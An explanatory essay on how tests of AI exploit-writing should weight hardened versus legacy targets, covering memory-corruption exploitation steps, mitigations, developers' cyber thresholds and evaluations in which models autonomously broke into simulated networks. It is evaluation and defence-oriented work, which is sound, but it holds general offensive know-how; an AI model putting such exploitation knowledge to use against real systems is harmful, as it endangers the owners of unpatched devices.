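# Weighting AI exploit tests by the systems that attackers can still reach

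## Exploits, protections and the systems that lack them

An exploit is an input or program that turns a flaw in software into control that the attacker should not have. Large language models can now write exploits. Companies, universities and government institutes test how well they do it by giving a model a flawed program and a time limit, then counting how often it gains such control. The results affect how widely a company releases a model. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview from the general public because it considered the model too good at finding security flaws, according to *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* (2026), an article on security technologist Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security. Anthropic gave access only to a select group of companies, so that they could scan and fix their own software.

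A tester can pick a hardened target, which has current patches and the standard protections switched on, or an easier one, such as a small practice program with a planted flaw. Real attackers encounter hardened targets, but also legacy systems, which are still in use but are out of support, unpatched or built without the standard protections. To judge what a model would let attackers do, an assessor therefore needs some knowledge of what systems people actually run when choosing test targets and weighting the results.

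### From a flaw to an exploit

Many of the flaws in these tests are memory-safety errors. A program keeps its data at numbered addresses in memory, and a pointer is a variable that holds such an address. Much system software is written in C or C++, as is much firmware, the software built into devices such as routers and cameras. These languages don't stop a program from following a pointer to the wrong place, so the programmer has to ensure that every access stays within bounds and that the memory is still in use.

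Programmers make memory-safety errors at a steady rate. The Open Source Security Foundation's *Compiler Options Hardening Guide for C and C++* (2025) cites Microsoft's finding that these errors made up 70% of its security defects from 2006 to 2018, and a similar figure from the Chrome browser team. Rewriting all C and C++ code in safer languages would take decades, and the guide quotes a rough estimate that it would cost $2.4 trillion.

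A pointer can run past the end of its object, or it can keep pointing at memory that the program has already freed and reused. In the first case, if a router's login page sets aside 64 bytes for a user name and never checks the length, an 80-byte name will overwrite the next 16 bytes of memory, most likely causing a crash.

Turning the crash into control takes several more steps, which Szekeres, Payer and colleagues set out in order in *SoK*, their 2013 survey of memory attacks and defences. The attacker makes a pointer invalid, then triggers the bug by getting the program to use it. The bad read or write leaks or overwrites data. The most useful thing to overwrite is an address that the program will later jump to, such as the return address, which tells the processor where to carry on when a function ends. The attacker needs a workable destination to put there, and the program has to load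 the altered address. The processor then runs instructions of the attacker's choosing, a stage called code execution.

After triggering the vulnerability, the attacker usually has to gain stronger control over memory before executing code. One corrupted pointer can cause another bad access, which corrupts a further pointer, so an overflow of a few bytes can grow into the ability to read and write wherever the attacker likes. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of exploits written by AI models, describes the work similarly and stresses how much of it is reasoning about the exact layout of memory while the program runs.

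Some attackers can reach their goal in fewer steps. Szekeres and colleagues give the example of a variable that records whether a user is an administrator. An attacker who logs in and then overwrites it gains administrator privileges without changing the program's code.

Other flaws involve no memory error. An attacker can immediately take control of a camera with a fixed factory password, or of a system whose web form passes its text straight to the command line, and the protections described next do not prevent this.

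### What each protection stops

A mitigation, or protection, makes a flaw harder to exploit without removing it. Each standard mitigation hinders a particular step of exploitation.

Stack canaries protect return addresses. The stack is the area of memory where functions keep their local variables and return addresses, and a canary is a secret value that the compiler places between the two. The function checks the value before it returns and stops the program if the value has changed. In the router example, an input long enough to reach the return address would overwrite the canary first. Canaries do not help with errors elsewhere in memory, and the compiler's usual setting adds them only to functions that it classifies as at risk.

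Non-executable memory stops the processor from running anything in data areas as code, so an attacker can no longer send instructions along with the oversized input and jump to them. Attackers responded by stringing together pieces of code already in the program, which the processor must be able to run.

Address space layout randomisation (ASLR) makes that reuse harder. The operating system loads the parts of a program at different addresses each time it runs, so the attacker does not know which address to write into the corrupted pointer. On Linux, the main program benefits only if its developer built it as position-independent code, which runs correctly at any address. Otherwise the libraries move but the main program stays at a fixed address. ASLR stops being effective if the attacker learns the addresses.

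Read-only relocations (RELRO) protect the table in which a program looks up the addresses of shared library functions. An attacker who can change an entry in this table can redirect the next call to that function. RELRO makes the table read-only once the system has filled it in. Partial RELRO leaves some entries writable, and OpenSSF does not consider it sufficient.

A sandbox confines a program so that an attacker who takes it over still cannot reach the rest of the system. Szekeres and colleagues leave sandboxes out of their analysis because they count an attack as successful once the attacker's code starts to run. The word also has a narrower use. The heap sandbox in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome and related browsers, keeps a corrupted object from giving direct access to memory outside the engine's own area.

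None of these protections removes the underlying vulnerability. Szekeres and colleagues concluded in 2013, based on real exploits, that attackers could defeat every protection then deployed. The protections do make attacks harder, and a failed attempt often ends in a crash, which OpenSSF considers better than a takeover.

Most of them also depend on someone switching them on when building the software. The GNU project's own release of its C compiler leaves some of them off by default, although many Linux distributions ship it with safer defaults. A developer may leave an option out for speed. Position-independent code, for example, reduces performance by 5 to 10% on 32-bit x86 processors, but has almost no effect on 64-bit ones. Precompiled libraries that a vendor buys keep the settings their maker chose, and one library without RELRO disables it for the whole application. OpenSSF warns that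 adding the protections can become impossible once customers have the program.

The most modern protections target the memory error itself. With memory tagging, the processor attaches a small label to each block of memory and to the pointers meant for it, and stops the program if the labels do not match. CHERI is a processor design in which every pointer carries bounds and permissions that the hardware checks at each use. Memory-safe languages such as Rust and Java have protections built in, which the NSA, the US signals-intelligence agency, lists as bounds checking, memory management and the prevention of data races. According to CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, code written in such a language needs no further work to stay memory-safe.

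### Three things called "legacy"

The word "legacy" covers at least three situations, and they help an attacker in different ways.

A modern build may be missing a patch. For example, an office file server may run a supported operating system, but its administrator has put off an update for two months. The flaw is then an N-day, which is publicly known, rather than a zero-day, which the people who could fix it do not yet know about. The attacker does not have to find the flaw and can work from a published description, and sometimes from the patch itself. But the server still has canaries, ASLR and its other protections, so the missing patch does not make it any easier to get from triggering the flaw to executing code.

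A build without mitigations can be new. A home router can ship this year with the vendor's latest firmware and have neither canaries nor ASLR because nobody turned them on. The attacker still has to find a flaw or read about one. After triggering it, though, the rest of the work is much easier because nothing checks the return address, and the address to jump to may well be the same on every router of that model.

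Abbasi, Wetzels and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges in Designing Exploit Mitigations for Deeply Embedded Systems*, found that none of the 20 operating systems they examined for the smallest devices supported ASLR. Vendors sometimes have little choice, because many of the chips in these devices lack the memory hardware that ASLR relies on. Expensive equipment can also lack protections. Abbasi and colleagues note that the attack tools released by a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers included exploits for high-end firewalls, and that none of these exploits had to bypass a mitigation.

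Some devices, such as a security camera whose maker has stopped issuing firmware, can no longer be updated. This gives attackers more time, because every flaw found in the camera stays open for as long as its owner keeps it plugged in, and an exploit written once keeps working. The end of support does not itself remove protections. All the mobile operating systems in the survey by Abbasi and colleagues supported canaries, non-executable memory and ASLR, and an old phone keeps the protections it had at its last update.

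An old router can be all of these at once, but a tester who reports a result for "legacy systems" without saying which kind omits the information readers most need. Turning protections off in a test simulates the new but badly built router and gives very little information about the file server. Discussions of patching, meanwhile, usually overlook missing protections. Schneier on Security usefully distinguishes systems that nobody can patch from systems that somebody could patch but does not, but a fully patched router without protections fits neither category.

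### Patchable and unpatchable, easy and hard to verify

A few weeks earlier, Schneier had drawn a fuller division with the computer scientist Barath Raghavan. In their April 2026 essay, *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity*, they sort systems by whether their owners can patch them and by how easily anyone can verify a flaw, meaning confirm that it is real and reproduce it. They classify their examples as follows.

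| Kind of system | Finding a flaw | Verifying it | Patching it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web applications in the cloud, built on standard software | Hard | Easy | Easy |
| Connected appliances and industrial equipment | Easy, even without powerful AI | Relatively easy | Hard or impossible |
| Large distributed systems and cloud platforms | Easy in the code | Hard, because thousands of services interact | Not stated |

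Based on this sorting, the essay advises owners to put systems they cannot patch or verify behind a restrictive layer that they can keep up to date. A thermostat or an industrial controller, for example, should sit behind a firewall with limited access to the internet. Where the parts of a system have to stay connected, each should have only the access it needs, and operators should be able to trace what happens between them. Schneier and Raghavan expect defenders to have the advantage eventually, above all on phones, browsers and the major internet services. They expect cars, electrical transformers, and networked banking and airline systems to face a few years of constant attacks first.

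The essay argues from examples and contains no counts, so an assessor cannot learn from it how many systems belong in each row. It also does not cover mitigations, so the table would list two unpatchable controllers side by side even if only one had canaries and ASLR. The essay's firewall advice does account for whether attackers can reach a device, which a count of unpatchable devices would miss. A fridge that no outsider can send data to is a poor target however bad its firmware, at least until the attacker gets into the house network some other way.

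Verification also matters to attackers, who will struggle to build a dependable exploit on a flaw they cannot reproduce. If so, the appliances and industrial equipment are the worst case, because their flaws are easy to confirm and no repair follows.

### What a success rate describes

A model's success rate on an exploit test depends heavily on the targets. ExploitGym, one of the larger tests, has 898 tasks based on real flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. Many of the ordinary programs are widely used open-source projects, such as FFmpeg, which handles video, and OpenSSL, which handles encryption. Wang and colleagues ran the tests both with and without the standard defences, and found that the defences cut the success rate substantially, but not to zero.

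That switch is valuable, but it changes only one of the ways a laboratory target differs from a home router. The model in ExploitGym receives the source code, the build instructions and an input that already triggers the flaw. Someone attacking a vendor's closed firmware often has no source code and may face an unfamiliar processor. For the browser tasks, Wang and colleagues took only flaws reported after 2024, when the V8 heap sandbox came on by default, so that the test would reflect the protection users have. That is the right decision for a benchmark of modern browsers, but it excludes older ones. There is still some overlap with deployed devices, since many routers run Linux.

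A test on hardened targets alone can understate the share of flaws a model could exploit across the systems that attackers can reach. The size of the error depends on how many of those systems lack mitigations, which the test does not measure. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model can exploit 5% of the flaws it meets in hardened targets and 40% of those in targets without mitigations. The published result would be 5%. If 30% of reachable systems lack mitigations, and flaws are spread evenly, the average over all of them is 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 40% = 15.5%, about three times the published result. If only 2% lack them, the average is 5.7%, close to the published result.

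The 40% figure is not reliable either. If it came from well-known Linux programs recompiled with the protections off, a model might do much worse on the firmware of a cheap camera, where the source code is unavailable and the running program is hard to inspect. It might also do better if the camera's code is less carefully written. Only a test on that kind of firmware would show which is true.

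## Deciding what the test result has to show

The hypothetical model in the last example exploits 5% of the flaws in hardened targets, 40% of those in targets without mitigations, and 15.5% on average across reachable systems. An assessor could reasonably publish any of these numbers, depending on what the reader has to decide. Assessors can use a test of exploit writing to answer at least three questions, and each question needs its own targets.

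A model's ceiling is the hardest system it can exploit. A developer needs to know it to judge whether the model could threaten the best-defended organisations. One success against a harder system is enough to raise the ceiling, provided the tester can rule out a fault in the test.

Exposure is the share of deployed systems that the model puts at risk. To estimate it, the tester needs a sample of the systems people actually run, including neglected and badly built ones. One successful exploit is almost no evidence of how large that share is.

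Uplift is what an attacker can do with the model beyond what they could do with existing tools. Measuring it requires comparing results on the same targets with and without the model. Uplift also depends on the attacker. A model might add nothing for an intelligence agency but a great deal for a teenager who can't program.

The three answers can differ widely for the same model. Suppose it breaks into an old router that has had a working public exploit for years. Exposure is high if millions of people still use that router, but the ceiling has hardly risen, and uplift is close to zero for anyone who could already run the public exploit. If the model instead finds and exploits a zero-day in a fully patched browser, it raises the ceiling and gives almost every attacker uplift. Exposure is large until the fix arrives, then shrinks as browsers update themselves.

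### How developers word their thresholds

Large AI developers publish frameworks that set capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which they must add safeguards or restrict a model. Most of the cyber thresholds concern the ceiling, uplift or both.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two cyber levels. A model is High if it removes bottlenecks that keep attackers from scaling up their operations, such as by automatically running whole operations "against reasonably hardened targets" or automatically finding and exploiting "operationally relevant vulnerabilities". A model is Critical if, equipped with tools, it can develop working zero-day exploits "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets given only a broad goal. OpenAI already places GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra at the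 Critical level, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

The part of High about "operationally relevant vulnerabilities" has no condition about hardening, so it can include legacy systems. An exploit for an unpatched router is relevant to a criminal who collects hijacked routers. OpenAI also fears that models at this level would increase the volume of existing attacks and so upset the balance between attack and defence, a harm that depends partly on weak systems. However, OpenAI tracks a category of risk only if the harmful outcome is "net new", meaning that attackers could not achieve it with existing tools at the same scale, for the same cost or with the same skills. Breaking into one old router does not meet that condition, but breaking into thousands of different router models for a few dollars each might.

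The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report by the developers' industry body, lists the thresholds of its member companies as they stood in January 2026. Companies revise these documents, so an assessor should check the current text before relying on any of them. In shortened form, the thresholds of the other five companies were:

| Company and level | What the model can do | Protection of the target |
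|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Give a moderately skilled attacker material uplift in finding new, high-value flaws and automating exploits for them | Not stated |
| Anthropic | Significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks, for example with new zero-day exploit chains | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind | Give enough uplift in high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Not stated |
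| Meta, Cyber 1 | Compromise a corporate-scale network from start to finish, automatically | "Best-practice-protected", for example fully patched and with multi-factor login |
| Meta, Cyber 2 | Find and reliably exploit critical zero-days before defenders can find and patch them | Current, popular software that follows best practice |
| Microsoft, High | Give an attacker of low to medium skill meaningful uplift in highly disruptive or destructive attacks | Not stated; targets include critical infrastructure |
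| Microsoft, Critical | Give a low-skilled attacker meaningful uplift in exploiting major flaws, or let a well-resourced expert carry out new and effective strategies | "Hardened", for the expert only |

Meta's third threshold covers large-scale fraud and does not involve exploits. Microsoft also has two lower levels, for help with gathering information and with simple attacks such as phishing.

Only OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft name protected targets, and the Forum notes that there is limited agreement on what counts as best practice in security. As a result, people can interpret the same test result differently. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes its protections, which include single sign-on, signed or encrypted internal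 traffic and a separate workstation for administrators. But AISI switched off Credential Guard, a Windows security feature, because it did not work well in the simulation. The machines' patches also dated from before September 2026, although AISI tested one of the models in November. A strict reader of Meta's "fully patched" would exclude this network, while a lenient one would accept a model's success there as evidence for Cyber 1.

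The thresholds for uplift are also vague. The Forum points out that developers have to judge for themselves what "significant" or "material" uplift means. It also leaves open whether uplift means helping one attacker carry out a very large attack, or helping many novices whose small attacks together overwhelm defenders. An assessor concerned with the second case needs to know how many systems novices could break, which depends on exposure.

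None of the companies' thresholds requires an estimate of the share of deployed systems at risk. Google DeepMind's comes closest because it depends on expected harm, which nobody can estimate without some idea of how many systems a model would help attackers break.

Legal requirements could in principle fill this gap. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the company's public summary under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice and its framework under California's frontier AI law. The upper two of its three cyber tiers repeat the High and Critical wording, including "hardened", and none of the three mentions legacy systems or representative targets. But its risk assessments may also draw on information other than model test results, such as external research and market analyses. Data on deployed systems would fit among these sources without any change to the tiers.

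The UK's AISI has moved towards harder targets. In April 2026 it tested Claude Mythos Preview on what it called a "small, weakly defended network" and then built a series of harder ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cybersecurity agency, published advice alongside the Zero Energy results. The advice listed by the magazine is all for people who run networks, such as taking offline any legacy system that they cannot scan, patch or monitor effectively. None of it covers which targets to use when testing models.

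### The case for hardened targets

Attackers could break many legacy systems long before language models existed. Schneier and Raghavan consider flaws in connected appliances easy to find even without powerful AI, and the firewall exploits that the Shadow Brokers released did not have to get past any mitigation. People with no programming skill have also broken into systems for years with code that skilled programmers prepared. If a free tool already breaks into a router, a model's success on the same router is weak evidence of uplift, however many such routers there are.

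Easy tests also make models hard to compare, because a suite that models rarely fail can show that a new model is at least as good as its predecessors but not how much better it is. AISI estimates time horizons, the length of task (measured by how long a human expert would need) that a model completes with a given reliability. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in AISI's narrow test suite, even with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Without the cap, the models would have failed too seldom for AISI to calculate a time horizon reliably.

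Zero Energy distinguished between models for a while. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 attempts that it completed, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12. But AISI had spent five months building the network and had expected no public model to beat it in 2026, so hardening delayed success for less time than AISI had planned. Time and cost can still distinguish models once success rates reach 100%. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

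Tests on hardened targets also show how much protections help, which tests on unprotected targets cannot. *Anthropic's Mythos is Here* (Mogull, 2026), by Rich Mogull, chief analyst at the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, describes Anthropic's finding that Mythos Preview discovered a number of flaws in the Linux kernel, many of which an attacker could trigger remotely. After several thousand scans, it had not exploited any of them remotely. It succeeded only in local privilege escalation, where an attacker who can already run programs on the machine gains further rights. Mogull credits the kernel's accumulated mitigations. That is plausible, but the only evidence here is the developer's own tests, and a better setup might have got further.

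The argument about existing tools applies only where somebody has written the tool. A ready-made exploit usually works on a particular flaw in particular versions of a product, and an obscure industrial gateway may have known flaws but no public exploit. A tester who wants to leave out legacy systems because they "already fall" should therefore check, for each device, that a working public exploit exists and that the attacker in question could run it.

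### The case for legacy targets

Attackers can only harm systems that somebody is using. Mogull welcomes the evidence that hardening works, but argues that fixing every open-source project would still leave tens of thousands of organisations exposed because they cannot patch fast enough, cannot patch at all or do not know what they run. He calls this the deployment gap, which includes custom business software, home routers and the operational technology (OT) that controls physical equipment. One indication of its size is that 28% of the public sector's IT estate was reported as "risky legacy" in 2024, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. Mogull's piece is an experienced practitioner's argument, and it gives no breakdown of the gap or measurements of deployed systems.

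Cheaper attacks can change which organizations get attacked, even if the same ones are vulnerable. A software firm with 50 employees has rarely faced an expert intrusion, because the few experts had better targets. *Offense at Scale*, by Irregular, a company that tests the offensive abilities of AI models, calls this "attacker scarcity". If models do the difficult steps cheaply, the small firm can become worth attacking too.

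A simple uplift test can miss a model that makes an attack profitable by lowering its cost. An attack pays on average if p × V is greater than C, where p is the chance of success, V is what a break-in is worth to the attacker and C is the cost of an attempt. Suppose breaking into a small firm is worth $3,000 and succeeds half the time. With $5,000 of expert labour, the attacker loses 5,000 − 0.5 × 3,000 = $3,500 on average. With a model and $100 of computing, the attacker gains 0.5 × 3,000 − 100 = $1,400 on average. The value at which a target becomes worth attacking, C ÷ p, falls from $10,000 to $200. The firm's defences and the chance of success haven't changed, so a tester who only asked whether existing methods could break in would record no uplift.

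These figures are invented, and a real attacker also has other costs, such as laundering the proceeds. But a run on Zero Energy with GPT-6.2 Astra typically cost $168, which suggests that computing costs in the low hundreds of dollars are realistic for much harder targets than this firm. Irregular supports its argument with evidence that models can now solve expert-level tasks, such as breaking an unusual digital signature scheme, but it has no data showing that attackers have turned to smaller victims.

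Novices may gain most from models on weak targets, and RAND, a US nonprofit research institution, has tested what novices can do with AI. Its first study gave people AI chatbots built on the leading models of August 2025 and up to eight hours to solve "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to retrieve hidden text. The participants were novices and technical users, a few of whom had a background in cybersecurity. RAND found no statistically significant uplift, and participants almost never solved the harder challenges even with AI.

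Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, then tried the same challenges with Claude Code, an agent that runs commands itself, using Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, and all of them for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful cybersecurity knowledge, and people intervened only to deal with hung processes. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that it is reasonable to assume unskilled novices can exploit many unpatched systems "very soon, if not now".

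The speed of the change is the best-supported part of this result. An assessor who had relied on the first study would have reported no measurable uplift, and that answer was out of date within a year. The cause is less certain because RAND changed both the models and how they were used, from a chatbot that gives advice to an agent that acts. RAND also did not repeat the trial with new participants, so the conclusion about novices rests on how little skill the prompts required. Extending the results from practice challenges to real unpatched systems is an inference too. Designers make sure that a practice challenge has a solution, but an attacker on a real network may find that the vulnerable service is unreachable or set up differently.

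Sperisen and colleagues also saw one model build on what another had already done to the same target, which saved time and money. Testers therefore need to restore every target to its original state between runs, unless they want to imitate a system whose owner only partly cleaned up after an earlier break-in.

They consider practice challenges close to saturation and want future tests to include active defenders who can detect and counter an attack. That is a strong argument for company networks. But home routers and cameras usually have nobody watching them, so a test without active defenders is a fair model of an attack on them.

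The NCSC expects AI to help attackers scale up attacks on "soft" targets more quickly than on "hard" ones, according to a summary of its post for defenders in the wiki *Frontier AI Cyber Capabilities*. The summary also describes AI-driven attacks as setting off noticeable alerts and being relatively easy to detect. That may be part of the reason, since an attack that sets off alarms will often fail against a network with a security team and succeed against one where nobody reads the alerts. If so, whether a target is "soft" depends as much on monitoring as on mitigations or patches.

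The sources for the agency's other forecasts are closer to first-hand. ITPro's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of UK critical infrastructure attacks* quotes a 2026 speech in which the head of the NCSC called it "highly likely" that by 2028 attackers will use AI "against known vulnerabilities in legacy technology" in the UK's critical infrastructure. RUSI hosted the speech, and its *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* says only "likely" but adds that the attacks would be at scale. The forecast concerns N-days, so a test of zero-day discovery in current browsers would check it poorly. In an assessment of the years to 2027, the NCSC also expects a divide between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and "a large proportion that are more vulnerable". Assured (2025) quotes an NCSC passage on the shrinking time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation,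 which singles out OT with lower levels of security.

These are all expert judgements about where attacks will go, and none measures what a model adds on a given legacy system, but they are still good grounds for including such systems in a test. Saturation matters less here than it does for the ceiling. If every new model can exploit 95% of the known flaws in unpatched file servers, the test no longer ranks models, but the 95% figure is still what we need to estimate exposure.

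### When success on hardened targets carries over

Testers could test only the hardest systems if a model that beats hardened targets could also beat everything easier. That inference is sound in one narrow case, where the targets are the same program built with and without canaries and ASLR. These protections take options away from the attacker and hardly ever add any, so a model that can exploit the protected build should also be able to exploit the unprotected one, given the same information and time.

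Outside that case, the shortcut assumes that difficulty runs along a single scale. AISI has found that the human scale, at least, doesn't hold for AI. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* quotes its statement that AI "struggles with some tasks humans do quickly" and easily completes others that people find hard. For instance, a cheap camera may be easy to exploit for a specialist who can open the case and attach a cable, but hard for a model that has only the firmware file.

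The shortcut also assumes that attacking different systems takes the same skills. Zero Energy tested attacks on a Windows company network, where the model had to recover an administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password. Success there is good evidence that a model can attack similar networks with weaker defences, but weak evidence that it can exploit memory-corruption flaws in routers or attack industrial controllers. AISI itself notes that the network had no legacy clutter, cloud services or real users, so it lacked most of the systems that an estimate of exposure would include.

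A third assumption is that the attacker works under the conditions of the test. AISI disabled the models' safeguards, a misconfigured router let them reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines, and no security team was watching. A novice attacking a weaker device has worse conditions, because they use the public version of the same model and one failed attempt may crash the device for good. But Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones, which would make the test harder than many real attacks. He also warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation.

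Even where all the assumptions hold, the shortcut gives only a minimum. The invented model from earlier exploits 5% of flaws in hardened targets. If 70% of reachable systems are hardened and the other 30% run the same programs without mitigations, the model's rate on that 30% is at least 5% but could be as high as 100%. The average across all systems then lies between 5% and 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 100% = 33.5%. Only a test on unprotected builds can narrow that range.

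Failure on hardened targets is even weaker evidence of how a model would do on less protected ones. Mythos Preview's failure to exploit the Linux kernel remotely doesn't show that it would fail on a device whose maker left out the kernel's protections, and GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on Zero Energy leaves its success rate on an ordinary small office network unknown. An assessor who tests only hardened targets and finds no successes learns something about the upper limit of the model's ability, but almost nothing about how exposed less protected systems are.

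The question therefore has to determine which targets the tester chooses and how they report the result. In the table, a stratum is a group of similar systems that the tester treats as one class, such as home routers without canaries.

| Question | Targets | Form of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling: what is the hardest system the model can beat? | Hardened systems of several kinds, including some that no earlier model has beaten | The hardest targets beaten, with successes, attempts, time and cost for each |
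| Exposure: what share of deployed systems does the model put at risk? | A sample from every stratum that attackers can reach, hardened and legacy | A success rate for each stratum and a weighted average, with a range for any stratum left untested |
| Uplift: what does the model add for a given attacker? | Systems that this attacker would plausibly choose, identical with and without the model | The difference in success rate, time or cost, with the attacker and the existing tools stated |

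## Counting legacy systems and finding which ones attackers reach

To estimate exposure, an assessor needs a list of the kinds of system in use, a rough count of each, and some idea of how many of them attackers can reach. The assessor should group systems by how they receive updates, because that largely determines how long a known flaw stays open. Grouping by operating system works badly, since a web server that an administrator updates every week and a camera that nobody has updated since installing it may both run the same version of Linux.

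Six classes of system cover most of what attackers encounter. The least familiar is network edge devices, which sit between an organisation's network and the internet. They include firewalls, office routers and the gateways that staff use to connect from home over a virtual private network (VPN).

| Class | Number in use | Support status | Patch delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktops and servers | Makers' telemetry, web statistics, owners' inventories | Published end dates, adjusted for paid extensions | Well recorded in organisations that run vulnerability scanners, poorly elsewhere |
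| Phones | Makers' figures for the versions in use | Date of the last security update | Makers' telemetry |
| Network edge devices | Internet scans, vendors' licence records | Vendors' end-of-support lists | Vulnerability scanners, for supported devices |
| Home routers and cameras | Sales figures, internet providers' records, scans | Vendors' lists, where they exist | Scans that reveal the firmware version |
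| Industrial controllers | Owners' inventories, sales figures, scans for industrial protocols | Vendors' product notices | Owners' maintenance records |
| Medical devices | Hospital inventories | Manufacturers' notices | Hospital maintenance records |

The table has less data for the systems near the bottom. Where a figure is missing, a blank entry with a wide range is better than a figure borrowed from the top. The patch delay of office computers, for instance, would be a poor estimate for infusion pumps, because hospitals and factories usually have to stop equipment to update it and so update it much less often.

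A count of legacy systems needs separate columns for support status and patch level. *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026), a fact sheet by the US agency CISA with the FBI and the UK's NCSC, defines a device as unsupported when its manufacturer no longer monitors it for defects or issues patches. An unsupported firewall can run the last firmware its maker released or be five versions behind. Patch levels vary just as much among supported systems. Microsoft ended general support for Windows 10 in October 2025, but owners who enrol in an extended programme still receive security updates, so the share of computers running Windows 10 overstates the share without patches.

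### Four ways to count and how each goes wrong

Internet scans come closest to showing what an outsider can reach. A scanner sends a request to each of the roughly four billion addresses in IPv4, the older internet addressing system, and records which ones answer. The reply often reveals the product and firmware version. Scans badly undercount most classes of device, because devices behind a firewall do not answer and a household's devices usually share one public address. IPv6, the newer system, has far too many addresses to try one by one.

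Scans also count things that are not legacy systems. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) describes the "canaries" of the security company VulnCheck, which are real vulnerable machines that it runs to watch attackers exploit them. A canary looks like a neglected server to a scanner. Other researchers run decoys that imitate industrial controllers, and these can considerably distort the count for a small class of systems. A device may also appear twice if its address changes during the scan.

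Suppose a month of scanning finds 10,000 addresses that respond like a certain controller, and a check suggests that 15% are decoys. That leaves 8,500 addresses of real devices. If one real device in five appeared at two addresses, there are about 7,100 devices (8,500 ÷ 1.2). This is a fair estimate of how many controllers are directly reachable, but the assessor still doesn't know how many exist in total.

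Vendor telemetry, the data that products send back to their makers, gives much better detail on versions and patches, but it covers only the vendors' customers. According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), the patching figures in the telecoms company Verizon's yearly breach report cover 13,000 organisations. The report credits researchers at Tenable and Qualys, which sell vulnerability scanners, so these are probably organisations that already look for their own flaws. The figures leave out a family with an old router or a small water company that has never bought a scanner.

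Changes in telemetry over time also need careful interpretation. Eclypsium (2026), which sells firmware security, reports that Verizon's dataset grew from 68.7 million recorded instances of vulnerabilities in 2022 to more than 527 million in 2025. Some of the growth may come from more organisations, or more of their machines, entering the data, so it does not mean that flaws became almost eight times as common on the average computer.

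For home devices, sales figures are often the only starting point. If a vendor sells the same number of cameras each year, each camera lasts L years and the vendor supports it for s years after sale, then the share of cameras in use that are out of support is 1 − s ÷ L. With three years of support and eight years of use, the share is 1 − 3 ÷ 8 = 62.5%. If owners keep the cameras for 12 years, it is 75%. If cameras last eight years but sales have been growing by 10% a year, it is about 53%, because more of the cameras are recent.

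Device lifetime is usually the input the assessor knows least well, because nobody records when a camera is thrown away. Market-share figures can also mislead, because a vendor with 5% of this year's sales may have made 20% of the devices still plugged in.

Audits count what organisations know they own. The UK figure for "risky legacy" IT in the public sector, quoted earlier, comes from an audit of this kind. An audit can include machines that no scanner could reach, but it depends on what each department thinks "legacy" means and leaves out equipment the department has forgotten. In its fact sheet, CISA tells organisations to scan their networks for undocumented edge devices, which would be unnecessary if inventories were complete.

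When two methods cover the same systems, the assessor can use one to correct the other. A hospital group might list 400 VPN gateways of one model while a scan of its address range finds 430. The extra 30 are decoys, duplicates or devices that the inventory missed, and checking a few by hand would show which.

### Unsupported edge devices in the US government

CISA's Binding Operational Directive 26-02, issued in February 2026, should produce an unusually thorough audit of one class of legacy system, the unsupported edge devices used by US federal agencies. According to Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices*, agencies had to update immediately any device for which a supported version was available, unless the update would break a mission-critical function. They had three months, until May 2026, to inventory the devices on CISA's list. They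 must replace devices that had already passed their end-of-support dates by February 2027, and the remaining identified devices within 18 months of the directive, by August 2027.

The directive binds only federal civilian agencies. It also covers their contracts for managed network hardware and hosted services, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *CISA shifts federal cyber security landscape with sweeping mandate*. CISA, the FBI and the NCSC only recommend the same steps to everyone else, including state governments, water companies and businesses.

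If CISA released totals by type of device from the agencies' inventories, assessors would have a measured share of out-of-support devices for one well-defined population, federal networks. Those networks are probably better maintained than most, so the figure would serve as a low estimate for businesses at large. The federal share will fall quickly, so a weight based on data from mid-2026 will be too high for federal networks by late 2027, while the same unsupported firewalls may still be running elsewhere.

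### How long known flaws stay open

The best recent figures on patch delay come from Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026). They cover flaws in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, a public list of flaws that attackers have already used. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of them in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. The typical organisation also had 50% more of these flaws to fix.

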